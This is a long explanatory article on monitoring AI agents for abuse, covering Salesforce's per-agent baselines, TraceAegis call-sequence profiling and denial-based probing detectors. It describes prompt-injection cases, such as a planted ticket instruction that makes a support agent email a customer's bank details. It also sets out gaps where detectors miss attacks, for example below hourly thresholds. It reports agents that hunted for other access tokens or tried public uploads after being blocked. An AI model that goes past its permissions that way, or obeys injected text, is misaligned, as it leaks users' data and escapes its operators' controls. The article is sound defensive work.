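*[un]prompted March 2026 Talks*, which ranks the conference's talks from their abstracts, summarizes the Salesforce method as "Asset Rarity + Query Complexity". By the time of the talk, the team had dropped query complexity. Two much simpler features, the number of calls and the frequency of access to sensitive data, had given better signals with far less engineering work.

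The team also simplified data collection. The original model combined several metadata tables to find each query's context, which took a lot of computing. A version that used a single table cut retraining time to a third of what it had been.

The speakers recommended measuring how much each feature helps predict abuse and keeping the smallest set that works well enough. This is sensible, but it requires known examples of abuse. Without them, a team can measure which features produce fewer alerts, but not which ones find more attackers.

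Query text may still be useful in other forms. In the May conference talk *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Huang (2026) presented a related proof of concept with more than 30 behavioral features, including keywords in database queries, the network addresses an agent used, and scores from automated checks for prompt injection and toxic language. The proof of concept used k-means clustering, which groups agents with similar behavior. An agent far from the center of every group stands out, even if it has always behaved that way. A baseline built only from that agent's own past would treat the behavior as normal.

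### The 14-day warm-up

The speakers told security teams to expect extra noise for about the first 14 days after adding a new agent, while its baseline is forming. They recommended including this warm-up period in the team's procedures and labeling the alerts it produces.

Many agents can be in warm-up at once on a platform where customers keep building them. If customers replaced 1% of the 12,000 active agents every day, nearly 1,700 would be less than two weeks old at any time. It is unclear from the summaries whether the count of fewer than 30 alerts a day includes those from agents in warm-up. If it doesn't, the full workload is larger.

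The amount of data collected in two weeks also depends on how busy the agent is. An agent that receives 150 prompts a day will have 2,100 in its baseline, while one that receives a single prompt a day will have 14. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has found the best warm-up for different types of agent. Until one does, an operator could require a minimum number of sessions as well as days. As a similar precaution, Salesforce's customer guide handles accounts with too few days of history separately.

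The warm-up is also a security problem, because misuse that starts on an agent's first day becomes part of its baseline. The other two levels may help, because the employees who use a new agent and the company that built it often have their own histories.

### Alerts that arrive a day late

The speakers described a pilot version that worked in batches. It built baselines overnight and compared each session with the previous day's baselines, so alerts came 12 to 24 hours after the activity. If an agent copied a customer list, the alert could start an investigation or help prevent a second theft, but it would arrive too late to stop the first.

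Salesforce warns customers about similar delays in its other products, where some built-in anomaly alerts can take hours. Its guide advises against using these alerts to block activity in real time and instead recommends fixed policies that look for known patterns, such as a limit on how much data one request can return.

The Agentforce team planned to reduce the delay by keeping baselines in fast storage and scoring sessions while they ran. If a session crossed a threshold that the speakers called "statistically impossible", the system would end it, revoke its token or lock down the agent without waiting for an analyst.

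Such a threshold should be used with care, because a very high score is strong evidence that something has changed but much weaker evidence that the change is malicious. A score of 111, as in Salesforce's fictional case, would be practically impossible if an employee's daily row counts followed a normal distribution, but an employee whose manager had asked for a full export would get the same score.

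The team chose a simple method based on distance from normal, even though a more complex algorithm might have been more accurate. The speakers reasoned that a language model can accurately explain a distance, but not the output of a deep neural network. A separate AI agent receives the feature values behind each alert and explains in plain English why the session was unusual, so readers don't need a background in security or data science.

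This seems a good trade when a system raises a few dozen alerts a day and a person must decide whether to act on each one. "This agent read 40 times its usual number of records, including a field it had never read before" gives an investigator two things to check, while an unexplained risk score of 0.97 gives none. But the explanation only describes the numbers, and a false alarm can also have a clear explanation.

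### What fewer than 30 alerts can show

The alert count is good evidence that the workload is manageable. At ten minutes each, 30 alerts take five hours a day. Levi says in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that the company's security operations were handling several hundred alerts a day from all sources, so 30 more would be a modest addition.

The count is much weaker evidence about security. The transcript summary gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 60,000 to 1, which is 1.8 million prompts divided by 30 alerts. A real signal-to-noise ratio would compare true alarms with false ones. The summary's ratio improves whenever a system raises fewer alerts, so a system that raised one a day would score 30 times better even if it missed real attacks.

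The number of alerts is also partly a choice. The speakers described simulating different sets of features and tuning the detection to produce the desired number of alerts. An operator can always raise the threshold until only the 30 strangest sessions remain each day. If real attacks doubled and the operator kept tuning to that target, there would still be 30 alerts.

Even a careful check of every alert wouldn't reveal how many attacks the system missed. The two invented cases below look identical to the analysts:

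| | Few attacks | Many attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive sessions a day | 10 | 200 |
| Abusive sessions that raise an alert | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Total alerts | 29 | 29 |
| Precision | 31% | 31% |
| Share of abusive sessions detected | 90% | 4.5% |

At the time of the talk, Salesforce was still building a process for marking past alerts as correct or incorrect. That process would let Salesforce calculate precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which matters because of the base-rate problem. The detection rate in the last row would still be unknown.

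Salesforce doesn't appear to have published a detection rate or a red-team result for this system by early December 2026. The abstract for Huang's talk in May gives no detection rate. Levi reports about 95% agreement between an AI triage agent and human analysts on past security cases, but that figure doesn't cover attacks that nobody noticed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that outside researchers found a way to extract data through Agentforce agents and that Salesforce has since fixed the flaw, but doesn't mention whether the researchers' tests set off any alarm.

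Searching for missed attacks by hand would be slow. If one session in 10,000 were abusive, an analyst who reviewed 1,000 random sessions without alerts would have less than a 10% chance of coming across one. The analyst might not recognize an abusive session without the prompts.

Staging attacks and counting how many the system detects is more practical. The Salesforce team planned to do this in a purple-team exercise, in which attackers and defenders from the same side work together. The system had to pass the exercise before customers would get automatic containment. The team also planned to tune the model on the staged attacks, so the results could overstate its performance, because a model tends to do better on attacks it was tuned to catch.

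A fair test would therefore set some attacks aside until the tuning was finished. If the system detected 40 of 50 such attacks, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The test should include attacks that keep the number of calls and the choice of fields close to normal, since a system that measures deviations is most likely to miss those.

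## The TraceAegis experiment: harmful sessions with normal call rates

An agent can do harm without making more calls than usual, for example by making one permitted payment to the wrong account or by making a familiar set of calls in the wrong order. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a series of actions can break a rule even if each action is permitted and no attacker is involved. A rate alarm doesn't react to such a session if the call rate is normal. Salesforce's baselines for each agent would probably miss it too if the agent read only the usual fields.

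### Two sessions with the same five calls

Suppose a shop's support agent handles questions about late parcels. It may read customer records and email couriers outside the company. In two invented sessions, it uses the same five tools once each, at one call a minute:

| Minute | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the support ticket | Read the support ticket |
| 2 | Look up the order | Look up the order |
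| 3 | Email an outside address | Read the customer's record |
| 4 | Read the customer's record | Email an outside address |
| 5 | Update the ticket | Update the ticket |

In session A, the agent asks the courier where the parcel is and then looks up the customer's contact details. In session B, an instruction planted in the ticket makes the agent copy the customer's bank details into the email. If the agent averages five calls per session, both sessions have a ratio to the baseline of 1 and a standard-deviation score of 0.

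A rule about order separates the two:

alarm if the agent emails an outside address after reading a customer record in the same session

This rule would also fire whenever the agent legitimately sent a courier a corrected delivery address. A narrower rule could check whether the email contains text from the record. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier response, or any one of its first five words that has more than four characters. It skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches, so an alarm based on this test would miss a bulk export of customer records. The corrected address would still match, so the rule also needs a list of fields that may leave the company.

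### How TraceAegis learns order and values

An operator can write a few such rules by hand. In *TraceAegis* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group tried to learn them from past sessions instead. They used the log of a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's system prompt or its reasoning.

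It works in four steps:

1. Give each tool a level, based on how early it appears in normal sessions. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level, and TraceAegis treats them as interchangeable.
2. Split each session into short chains that run down the levels. If a clinic's agent looks up symptoms, asks which departments fit, and then contacts orthopedics and psychiatry, the session becomes two chains, one for each department.
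3. Have a language model turn similar chains into rules about values. For example, sessions that sent knee pain and arm pain to orthopedics become one rule that covers both symptoms.
4. Check new sessions. An unfamiliar chain raises an alarm. If every chain is familiar, a language model compares the values with the rules, and a mismatch raises an alarm.

If the support agent had always emailed the courier before reading the customer's record, the order check would flag session B. But if the log also contained sessions with corrected addresses, both call orders would be normal. TraceAegis would put the two tools on the same level and split them into separate chains, so only the value check could catch the theft. That check is lenient because the model is instructed to accept a set of values if at least one item matches and to tolerate extra items. An email with a normal parcel number and stolen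 bank details might pass.

Additional sessions can add permitted patterns to the profile but never remove any. If a harmful session gets into the training data, its patterns therefore stay permitted until someone rebuilds the profile without that session.

### What the experiment found

Liu and colleagues built two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions contained new sequences of calls, caused by tasks outside the agent's purpose or by malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences but wrong values, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

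| Agent | Calls per normal session | Calls with a new sequence | Calls with wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4.67 | 3.41 | 6.63 |
| Purchasing | 9.00 | 7.29 | 10.19 |

The team didn't test a rate alarm, but these averages suggest that one would have done badly. The abnormal sessions averaged between 0.7 and 1.4 times the normal number of calls. An alarm set at three times the normal average would go off at 15 calls in the clinic and 28 in purchasing. Some abnormal sessions may have reached those numbers, but the average one was well below them.

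The comparison methods were five language models that judged the sessions without a learned profile. The team also ran TraceAegis with each of the five. The published scores fit a test on 300 abnormal and 300 normal sessions, which gives these counts for the two best models:

| Agent and model | Detected, model alone | False alarms, model alone | Detected, TraceAegis | False alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
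| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 15 | 289 | 10 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 233 | 6 | 291 | 23 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 12 | 280 | 21 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 7 | 280 | 18 |

With these models, TraceAegis detected 93% to 97% of the abnormal sessions, while the models alone detected 49% to 78%. The biggest gain was on purchase requests with wrong values, where GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of 150 alone and 130 with TraceAegis. But false alarms also rose in three of the four rows. The choice of model matters a lot, since TraceAegis with the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrongly flagged about 36% of normal clinic sessions.

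Splitting sessions into chains contributed more than the value rules did. In the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, precision fell from 97% to 65% without the chains, and to 90% without the value rules.

Those precision figures come from a test in which half the sessions were abnormal. For an operator with 10,000 sessions a day, one of them bad, even TraceAegis's lowest false alarm rate in the table, 3.3%, would produce about 330 false alarms a day. Liu and colleagues also wrote the tasks, built the tools and designed the anomalies. Real users would probably make more unusual but harmless requests than the generated tasks contain, so the false alarm rate in production could be higher. Many of the sessions with wrong values contain ordinary mistakes, such as sending a service request to the equipment division, and are weak evidence of how well TraceAegis detects theft.

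A separate red-team test at a technology company is closer to a real attack. The target was an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages, the last two being a check of the running program and a report. The testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In some runs, this made the agent write its report before doing the check. In others, a script that opened an outside connection replaced an ordinary web address. TraceAegis detected 132 of these 140 anomalies (94%). However, the agent's workflow was largely fixed, which makes steps out of order easier to detect, and Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test.

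### Later tests on other workloads

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, ran TraceAegis on sessions from other research groups. It raised false alarms on 3.4% of normal sessions, and its detection rate varied widely:

| Test data | Abnormal sessions | Detected by TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (safety tests) | 111 | 96.4% |
| AgentErrorBench (failures without an attacker) | 200 | 94.5% |
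| ATBench (a broad mix of risks) | 497 | 34.6% |

The normal and abnormal sessions came from different sources, so a detector could score well just by recognizing the source. That makes the 34.6% look even worse. But every detector worked from the same simplified graph of each session, which may have left out values that TraceAegis needs. Zhang and colleagues were also presenting a competing detector, Skynet, which detected 82.7% of the ATBench sessions with a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

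*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations, including TraceAegis's. None varied the share of attacks, and only *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested simpler detectors of their own. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.936 when all the tools were familiar. When the researchers hid the tool names, as if every tool were new, its AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A model that used no tool names, only features such as session length and the variety of tools, stayed at 0.830. A sequence detector can therefore do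 worse than a much cruder one after a large change of tools.

The results on a second benchmark were even worse. Every detector the team trained on synthetic sessions scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded agent runs from elsewhere. These results are a reason to doubt that a profile from one workload would work on another, although the tests did not include TraceAegis. None of these 2026 studies used ordinary production traffic, so TraceAegis's low false alarm rate on its own data has not been confirmed on real workloads.

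### When one permitted call does the harm

An order check can't detect harm from a single call with a changed argument, such as a different file path or account number. Zavrak's results are the closest available evidence. In one test run, the detector found 87% of sessions where the attacker had changed both the arguments and the tools' responses, but only 37% of the 57 sessions where only the arguments differed. A different file path may look much like the paths the agent normally uses.

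This detector used the text of the arguments and responses, each cut off at 512 characters, and had an AUROC of 0.917. With only the tool name, a numeric fingerprint of the arguments and the response length, its AUROC fell to 0.64. Logs that omit arguments, as Claude Code's do by default, would therefore support only the weaker version of the detector.

Another option is to compare each call with the user's request. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues found that it scored 0.93 on the recorded runs without any training on them. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only about 10% of its alarms would be true with Llama 3.3, an open model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 32% on those runs and 5% on the synthetic sessions. The monitor also needs the user's request,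 which an operator with Salesforce's privacy rules couldn't give it. Requiring a person's approval before a payment or a mass deletion is safer than relying on any of these detectors.

### What a sequence profile costs

A sequence profile needs much more data than a rate baseline. An agent with 20 tools has one average number of calls per session, but 400 possible pairs of consecutive calls and 8,000 possible triples. If Liu and colleagues tested on 300 of their 1,300 normal sessions, they had 1,000 left to build each profile. An agent that runs 200 sessions a day would produce that many in five days, but one that runs 10 a day would take more than three months.

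Detectors of unusual behavior can also miss short sessions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes one that starts scoring only at the 20th event in a session. Session B would have ended long before that point. The benchmark's original runs had three to five calls, so the researchers joined them into sessions of about 51 calls and trained each identity's profile on 24 of these sessions.

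A profile, like a rate baseline, goes out of date when the model changes. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 runs of coding agents. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to its highest tested setting increased the average from 24.2 to 43.4. The surrounding software also affects which tools an agent uses. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a generic setup and 92% in Claude Code. An upgrade can therefore change both the rate and the sequence of calls while the agent's job stays the same.

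*Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that an outdated baseline can cause needless alarms or a false sense of coverage, and recommends suspending the agent until it has a new baseline. Suspension would seriously disrupt a company that depends on the agent. If the operator controls the upgrade, it can use sandbox runs to build a provisional baseline, as it can for a new agent. The log should record the model version in any case, so that an investigator can tell whether a rise in alarms began with an upgrade.

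Changes to tools have similar effects. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that updates to tool servers disrupted agents' established workflows and led to many redundant errors as the agents tried to adapt. These repeated attempts could set off both rate and sequence alarms.

Handwritten rules for the most dangerous combinations take less work to maintain. A rule against sending bank details outside the company depends on the agent's job, so it stays valid when a new model makes half as many calls. The operator still has to update it whenever the agent gets another tool that can send data out.

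## SecureAuth's probing detector: how to count denied access

When a permission rule blocks a tool call, the log shows what the agent tried to do, often before it has done any harm. Denials can therefore give an early warning, but they are also common in harmless work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a denial by the classifier that reviews tool calls. At that rate, a rule that flagged every session with a denial would raise about 1,000 alarms a day for an operator with 10,000 daily sessions.

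A better rule can count blocked calls, measure their share of all calls, or count the different tools involved. SecureAuth, which sells software for managing logins and access, counts different tools in its detector for "policy probing", which is when an agent tries one forbidden thing after another.

### What a denial can mean

The simplest explanation is a wrong permission. If an administrator lets a refund agent look up orders but forgets the payment tool, every refund fails. The agent may then retry, so a single mistake can leave hundreds of records.

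Calls can also be denied for reasons other than missing permissions. KavachOS, an open-source library for controlling what agents may do, also blocks calls that exceed a rate limit, fall outside permitted hours or come from an unlisted network address. A classifier can also block harmless calls by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, a harmless session of 400 calls would contain one or two denials on average.

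A more worrying explanation is that the agent is looking for another route to its goal. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens without asking for permission. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says the classifier blocked that attempt. In both cases the agent was trying to finish the user's task, and its second attempt was more dangerous than its first.

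Hostile text can also cause an agent to make requests that are denied. Mooney's *MCP security risks* gives the example of a hidden prompt that makes a model repeatedly try to open a restricted resource. Microsoft treats an agent's failed access attempts as a possible sign that an attacker has stolen the agent's token and is trying it on resources it doesn't cover.

A good denial record helps to tell these cases apart. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation of an agent platform, describes denial records that list the user, the tool and the permissions the call would have needed. Solace logs failures of tools that did run as a different type of event, so an outage doesn't look like a wave of denials. But the denial records leave out the tool's arguments. An investigator couldn't tell from 300 such records whether the agent had asked for one customer's file 300 times or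 for 300 different files.

### Four published rules

SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a probing detector that counts the distinct tools a policy blocked a user's agents from calling within one hour. Five or more blocked tools raise a medium-severity anomaly, and ten or more raise a high-severity one. An agent that only retries a single blocked tool never triggers the detector. The thresholds don't use a historical baseline because the policy already forbids all of these calls.

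The anomaly lists up to 50 blocked tools, with the number of blocked calls for each. SecureAuth tells reviewers to use this list to distinguish a probing agent from a legitimate workflow that the policy blocks. The count covers all of a user's agents, so five agents that each lack one permission would reach the threshold even if none of them were probing.

KavachOS's *Anomaly detection* warns when more than 20% of an agent's recent calls were denied, by default over the past 24 hours. The rule has no minimum number of calls, so one denial in an agent's first four calls is enough to trigger a warning. It runs only when the operator's own software requests a scan.

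For permission errors, Mooney recommends a baseline rule built with Datadog's anomaly detection. Obey and Massey (2021) explain in *Detect security threats with anomaly detection rules* that Datadog offers this for denied requests because the normal number differs so much between accounts that a single fixed threshold may raise many false alarms. Mooney's sample search looks for the web status codes 401, which usually means the caller has not logged in properly, and 500, which means a server fault. It omits 403, the usual code for a caller who has logged in but lacks permission. Adding 403 and moving 500 to a separate alarm would correct this.

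The oldest of the four rules comes from a security benchmark for cloud accounts. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon CloudWatch* describes an alarm that goes off when a search of CloudTrail finds one or more access-denied or unauthorized-operation errors. According to Tenable's *4.1 Ensure unauthorized API calls are monitored*, the window is five minutes, and people browsing the management website can set off the alarm because the site tries to load optional information they may lack permission to see. AWS's automated compliance check fails if the operator adds any condition to the search. To pass the check, an operator who wants an alarm only for agents has to keep the original and build a second one.

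### Two sessions, five thresholds

Suppose two agents each run for an hour and do nothing else that day. In session A, a permission rule blocks 300 of the agent's 400 calls, all to the payment tool. In session B, it blocks 6 of 200 calls, each to a different tool, such as payroll, source code and user accounts. The table includes SecureAuth's separate rule for the number of blocked calls and a simple baseline rule for agents that normally average two denials an hour. The baseline rule's threshold is three standard deviations above that average.

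| Rule | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| KavachOS: more than 20% of calls denied | 75%, alarm | 3%, no alarm |
| SecureAuth: 5 or more distinct tools blocked | 1, no alarm | 6, alarm |
| SecureAuth: 10 or more calls blocked | 300, alarm | 6, no alarm |
| Baseline: 7 or more denials in an hour | 300, alarm | 6, no alarm |
| Cloud benchmark: 1 or more denials in five minutes | Alarm | Alarm |

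The share rule catches only session A, and the distinct-tool rule catches only session B. Session A is probably a missing permission and a retry loop, so a ticket is enough. Session B has a fiftieth as many denials but looks much more like an agent searching for a way in, so someone should be paged. The cloud alarm fires on both if the denied requests went to Amazon's services, but it gives the person on duty no reason to treat them differently.

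SecureAuth's two rules together catch both sessions. KavachOS might too, depending on how the reasons for the denials are worded, because it raises a separate critical finding when a recorded reason mentions insufficient permissions, privilege or escalation. KavachOS also publishes sample code that permanently revokes an agent after three denials for insufficient permissions in an hour. In session A, that code would shut down the agent within moments for what is probably an administrator's mistake.

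The result for session A also depends on the agent having done nothing else that day. If it had made at least 1,100 other calls without a denial, the 300 denials would be at most 20% of the total, and the share rule would not trigger. For a support agent that makes 2,400 ordinary calls a day, the share would be only 11%. Calculating the share per session avoids this problem. The rule should also require a minimum number of calls. SecureAuth's error-rate detector, for example, requires at least 20 calls and five errors in an hour.

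Software can stop a retry loop without waiting for an alarm. Claude Code stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and turns to the user. If no user is present, Anthropic says, it ends the process. This rule would have stopped session A by the 20th denial. Session B would have continued unless three of its six denials came in a row, so such a rule doesn't replace the distinct-tool alarm.

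### What counts as a different target

The distinct-tool rule can miss probing through a single tool. If an agent with a shell tries to read a password file, create a user and copy a database, all three blocked attempts count as one tool. Session A might also have been probing. If its 300 denials were attempts to pay 300 different accounts, SecureAuth's probing count would still be 1.

If the detector counted distinct pairs of tool and target, session A would score 1 if the agent kept retrying the same payment and 300 if it tried a different account each time. This requires a log that includes tool arguments, but Solace's audit log excludes them and Claude Code's omits them by default. It also creates new false alarms, since an agent that works through a folder of 300 files it can't open would score 300. An operator can keep both counts and page someone only when the distinct-tool count is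 high or the targets are sensitive.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a similar preview detector for cloud requests. It reports an agent's identity when the agent repeatedly triggers permission errors by attempting changes across multiple methods and services. A method is a single operation, such as creating a user, so counting by method is finer than counting by tool. The general version of this finding lists up to ten failed actions, with the number of attempts for each. The agent version relies on the log of administrative changes, so it probably misses an agent that only tries to read data it shouldn't see.

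A patient attacker can also stay below an hourly threshold. An agent that tried four forbidden tools an hour could try 96 in a day without setting off SecureAuth's detector. A second count over 24 hours, with a threshold of perhaps ten tools, would catch this in the third hour and could open a ticket.

Dismissing a false alarm can also hide a real attempt that follows it. If the same pattern recurs for the same user before the episode closes, SecureAuth updates the dismissed anomaly instead of opening a new one. The review queue shows only open anomalies by default, so reviewers could miss the real attempt unless they also check dismissed anomalies whose severity has risen.

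### Why three standard deviations misleads for small counts

The baseline rule in the table fires at seven denials, and session B stops at six. The threshold comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur in a fixed period. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Iowa State University's *Control Charts for Counts (Attributes Data) Part 2* (2015) works out the limit for a mean of two:

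limit = 2 + 3 × √2 = 6.24

A count is a whole number, so seven is the first value above the limit. The chance of seven or more denials in an hour is the same as in the earlier example of an agent that averages two calls an hour:

P(7 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.45%

In a normal distribution, 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. An operator with 500 such agents makes 12,000 hourly checks a day, which would produce about 16 false alarms if the counts followed a normal distribution, but about 54 if they followed a Poisson distribution.

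The difference arises because a small count can't fall below zero but can occasionally rise far above its mean. Black (2012), in *An Economic Alternative to the c Chart*, considers the normal approximation of little use for small counts and argues for calculating the true error rates. For the same 500 agents, these are:

| Average denials per hour | 3σ limit | Alarm at | Share of hours with a false alarm | False alarms a day |
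|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 1 | 4.9% | 585 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 3 | 1.4% | 173 |
| 2 | 6.24 | 7 | 0.45% | 54 |
| 10 | 19.49 | 20 | 0.35% | 41 |

The first row shows the worst case. If an agent averages fewer than about 0.09 denials an hour, or one every 11 hours, the limit falls below 1 and every denial sets off the alarm. SAS shows the same effect with needle injuries in a hospital, where a standard control chart marked each injury as unusual even though no week had more than one.

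The remedy is to choose the threshold from the Poisson distribution. With a mean of two, raising the threshold from seven to eight cuts the false alarms among 500 agents from 54 a day to 13. A threshold of nine gives about three a day, and a threshold of ten gives about one every two days. SecureAuth's threshold of ten blocked calls would therefore work well for these agents, even though it isn't based on their past activity.

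This calculation assumes that denials are independent, but they aren't when agents retry. Suppose the agents still average two denials an hour, but they try four times at each obstacle and are denied every time. They then meet one obstacle every two hours on average. In 9% of hours they meet two or more, which produces at least eight denials, so an alarm at seven would fire falsely about 1,080 times a day. If the operator measures the standard deviation from the data, the limit rises to 10.5 and false alarms fall to about 173 a day, still more than ten times what the normal curve predicts.

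Statisticians model such bursts with distributions that have a wider spread, such as the negative binomial used in JMP's *Control Limits for G Charts* (2021). Counting each obstacle once, however often the agent retries, is easier. SecureAuth's distinct-tool count does this, which is a good statistical reason to prefer it to a count of blocked calls when denials are rare.

### What denials miss

An agent with excessive permissions is rarely denied anything. If the agent in session B had had administrator access, all six calls would have succeeded, and no rule in the comparison would have raised an alarm. Mooney warns that when a server runs a command that an attacker has slipped into a tool call, the command runs with whatever privileges are available.

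A team may have few denials because its agents behave well or because it has turned off the checks that produce denials. Broad permissions are common. In mid-2026, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow shell commands. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost anything, so they were practically as broad as allowing every command.

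Tenable suggests that an organization with too many alerts might give users additional read access solely to reduce them, although it also says to review the extra access. Doing this for an agent removes the alert by allowing the action that was denied. It is safer to leave the agent's permissions as they are and change its instructions so that it stops making the denied call.

Removing unused permissions also makes denials more informative. Suppose an agent is allowed to call 40 tools but has used only nine in the past three months. If the operator removes its access to the other 31, a hijacked session can do less damage, and any attempt to use those tools appears in the log as a denial. AWS recommends using CloudTrail's usage records to decide which permissions to remove, and combining daily automated analysis with periodic human reviews.

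An alarm on first use can cover some of the remaining gap. SecureAuth reports when a user calls a tool for the first time in at least 90 days, even if the call succeeds. KavachOS records an informational finding when an agent reaches a resource without explicit permission. Either could have flagged session B's six tools if the calls had succeeded. They would also fire whenever someone gave an agent a new task, so they are better suited to opening a ticket than to paging someone on call.

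Even with tight permissions, an attack may produce only one denial. In an investigation that AWS describes, the first suspicious event was a denied attempt to create a user called "adm1n" through a role meant for web development. About 92 minutes later, the intruder was using one of the company's AI models. The distinct-tool rule would miss a single denial, and so would the share rule unless the agent had made fewer than five calls. The cloud benchmark alarm would have fired, but someone who received it several times a day might well have ignored it.

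This warrants an alarm on a single event, because a web developer has no reason to create users. Solace suggests an alarm on any denied request to its control plane, which manages the agents. Similarly, when an agent's identity looks up its own permissions, Google Cloud rates the severity as low if the request was authorized and high if it wasn't. The 956 secrets read at OpenAI, discussed later, show how the same reasoning applies to refused attempts to read secrets.

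### The surge after a policy change

When an administrator tightens a policy, it can block calls from many agents within minutes. If the change blocks one tool, SecureAuth's alarm on the count of blocked calls could fire for every user whose agents retry, but its probing detector won't fire. The probing detector could also fire if the change blocks five tools.

The pattern across agents usually reveals the cause. If 80 of 100 agents meet denials in the same ten minutes, a configuration change is much more likely than 80 attacks. Since early 2026, AWS (2026) has been adding the identifier of the responsible policy to its access-denied messages, at least for requests within the same account or organization. An alarm can use this to group denials by policy and report, for example, that 312 of the last 330 came from a policy that changed at 13:58. AWS tells operators to fix such a denial by opening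 the policy, finding the statement that blocks the action and removing the block if it no longer applies.

Grouping by policy works only when a policy explicitly forbids the action. If an administrator removes a permission, the request fails because no policy allows it, so there is no blocking policy to include in the message. The operator also needs a record of permission changes. AWS's benchmark controls include an alarm on such changes and list the CloudTrail events to search for, such as attaching a policy to a role or deleting a policy. The operator can mark these events on a chart of denials. AWS says that matching anomalies with configuration changes speeds up the search for a cause.

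An automatic marker shows when a policy changed but not what its author expected. The person who makes the change can add a short annotation:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01 13:58 UTC |
| Change | Block customer_export for support agents |
| Policy | support-agents, version 14 |
| Changed by | l.ferreira |
| Expected effect | Denials on customer_export for about 40 agents |
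| Ends or needs review | 2026-12-02 14:00 UTC |

The alarm can then hold back denials that match the annotation on policy, tool and agent, and open one ticket for the whole surge. Denials on any other tool should still count. Pausing all denial alarms would be dangerous because some agents will respond to the new block by looking for another route, like the agent that searched for other tokens after an authentication error. The distinct-tool count is most useful in the hours after a policy change.

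The annotation needs an end date because a surge can become the baseline, as it can in CloudWatch. Obey and Massey say that Datadog keeps an anomaly open until the behavior stops or has lasted for a set time, such as 24 hours, and become the new normal. The operator should fix the agents' instructions or permissions before then and exclude the surge from the baseline. An attacker with a stolen administrator account can also annotate a malicious change, so someone other than the annotation's author should confirm the change.

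## Stolen model access and runaway loops: alarms on sustained cost

The intruder in AWS's investigation was running one of the company's AI models about 92 minutes after the denied attempt to create a user. Successful requests leave no denials in the log, but every model request costs money. A rise in cost can therefore reveal an outsider running models with a stolen credential, or an agent repeating the same step without making progress.

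The CNCF post advises operators to alert on cost first and look for the cause afterwards, because sudden spikes almost always come from a bug. That advice is based on the author's own agents and doesn't mention theft. A stolen credential can produce the same spike, so whoever receives the alarm should consider both a bug and theft.

### Stolen keys

The security company Sysdig began reporting on stolen model access, which it calls LLMjacking, in 2024 and within months found a growing market for it. Some sellers use a reverse proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the stolen accounts and hides the credentials. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* covers a campaign from December 2025 to January 2026 in which Pillar Security counted about 35,000 attack sessions. The campaign's organizer ran a business reselling the access.

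Resold access can also make other attacks cheaper. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

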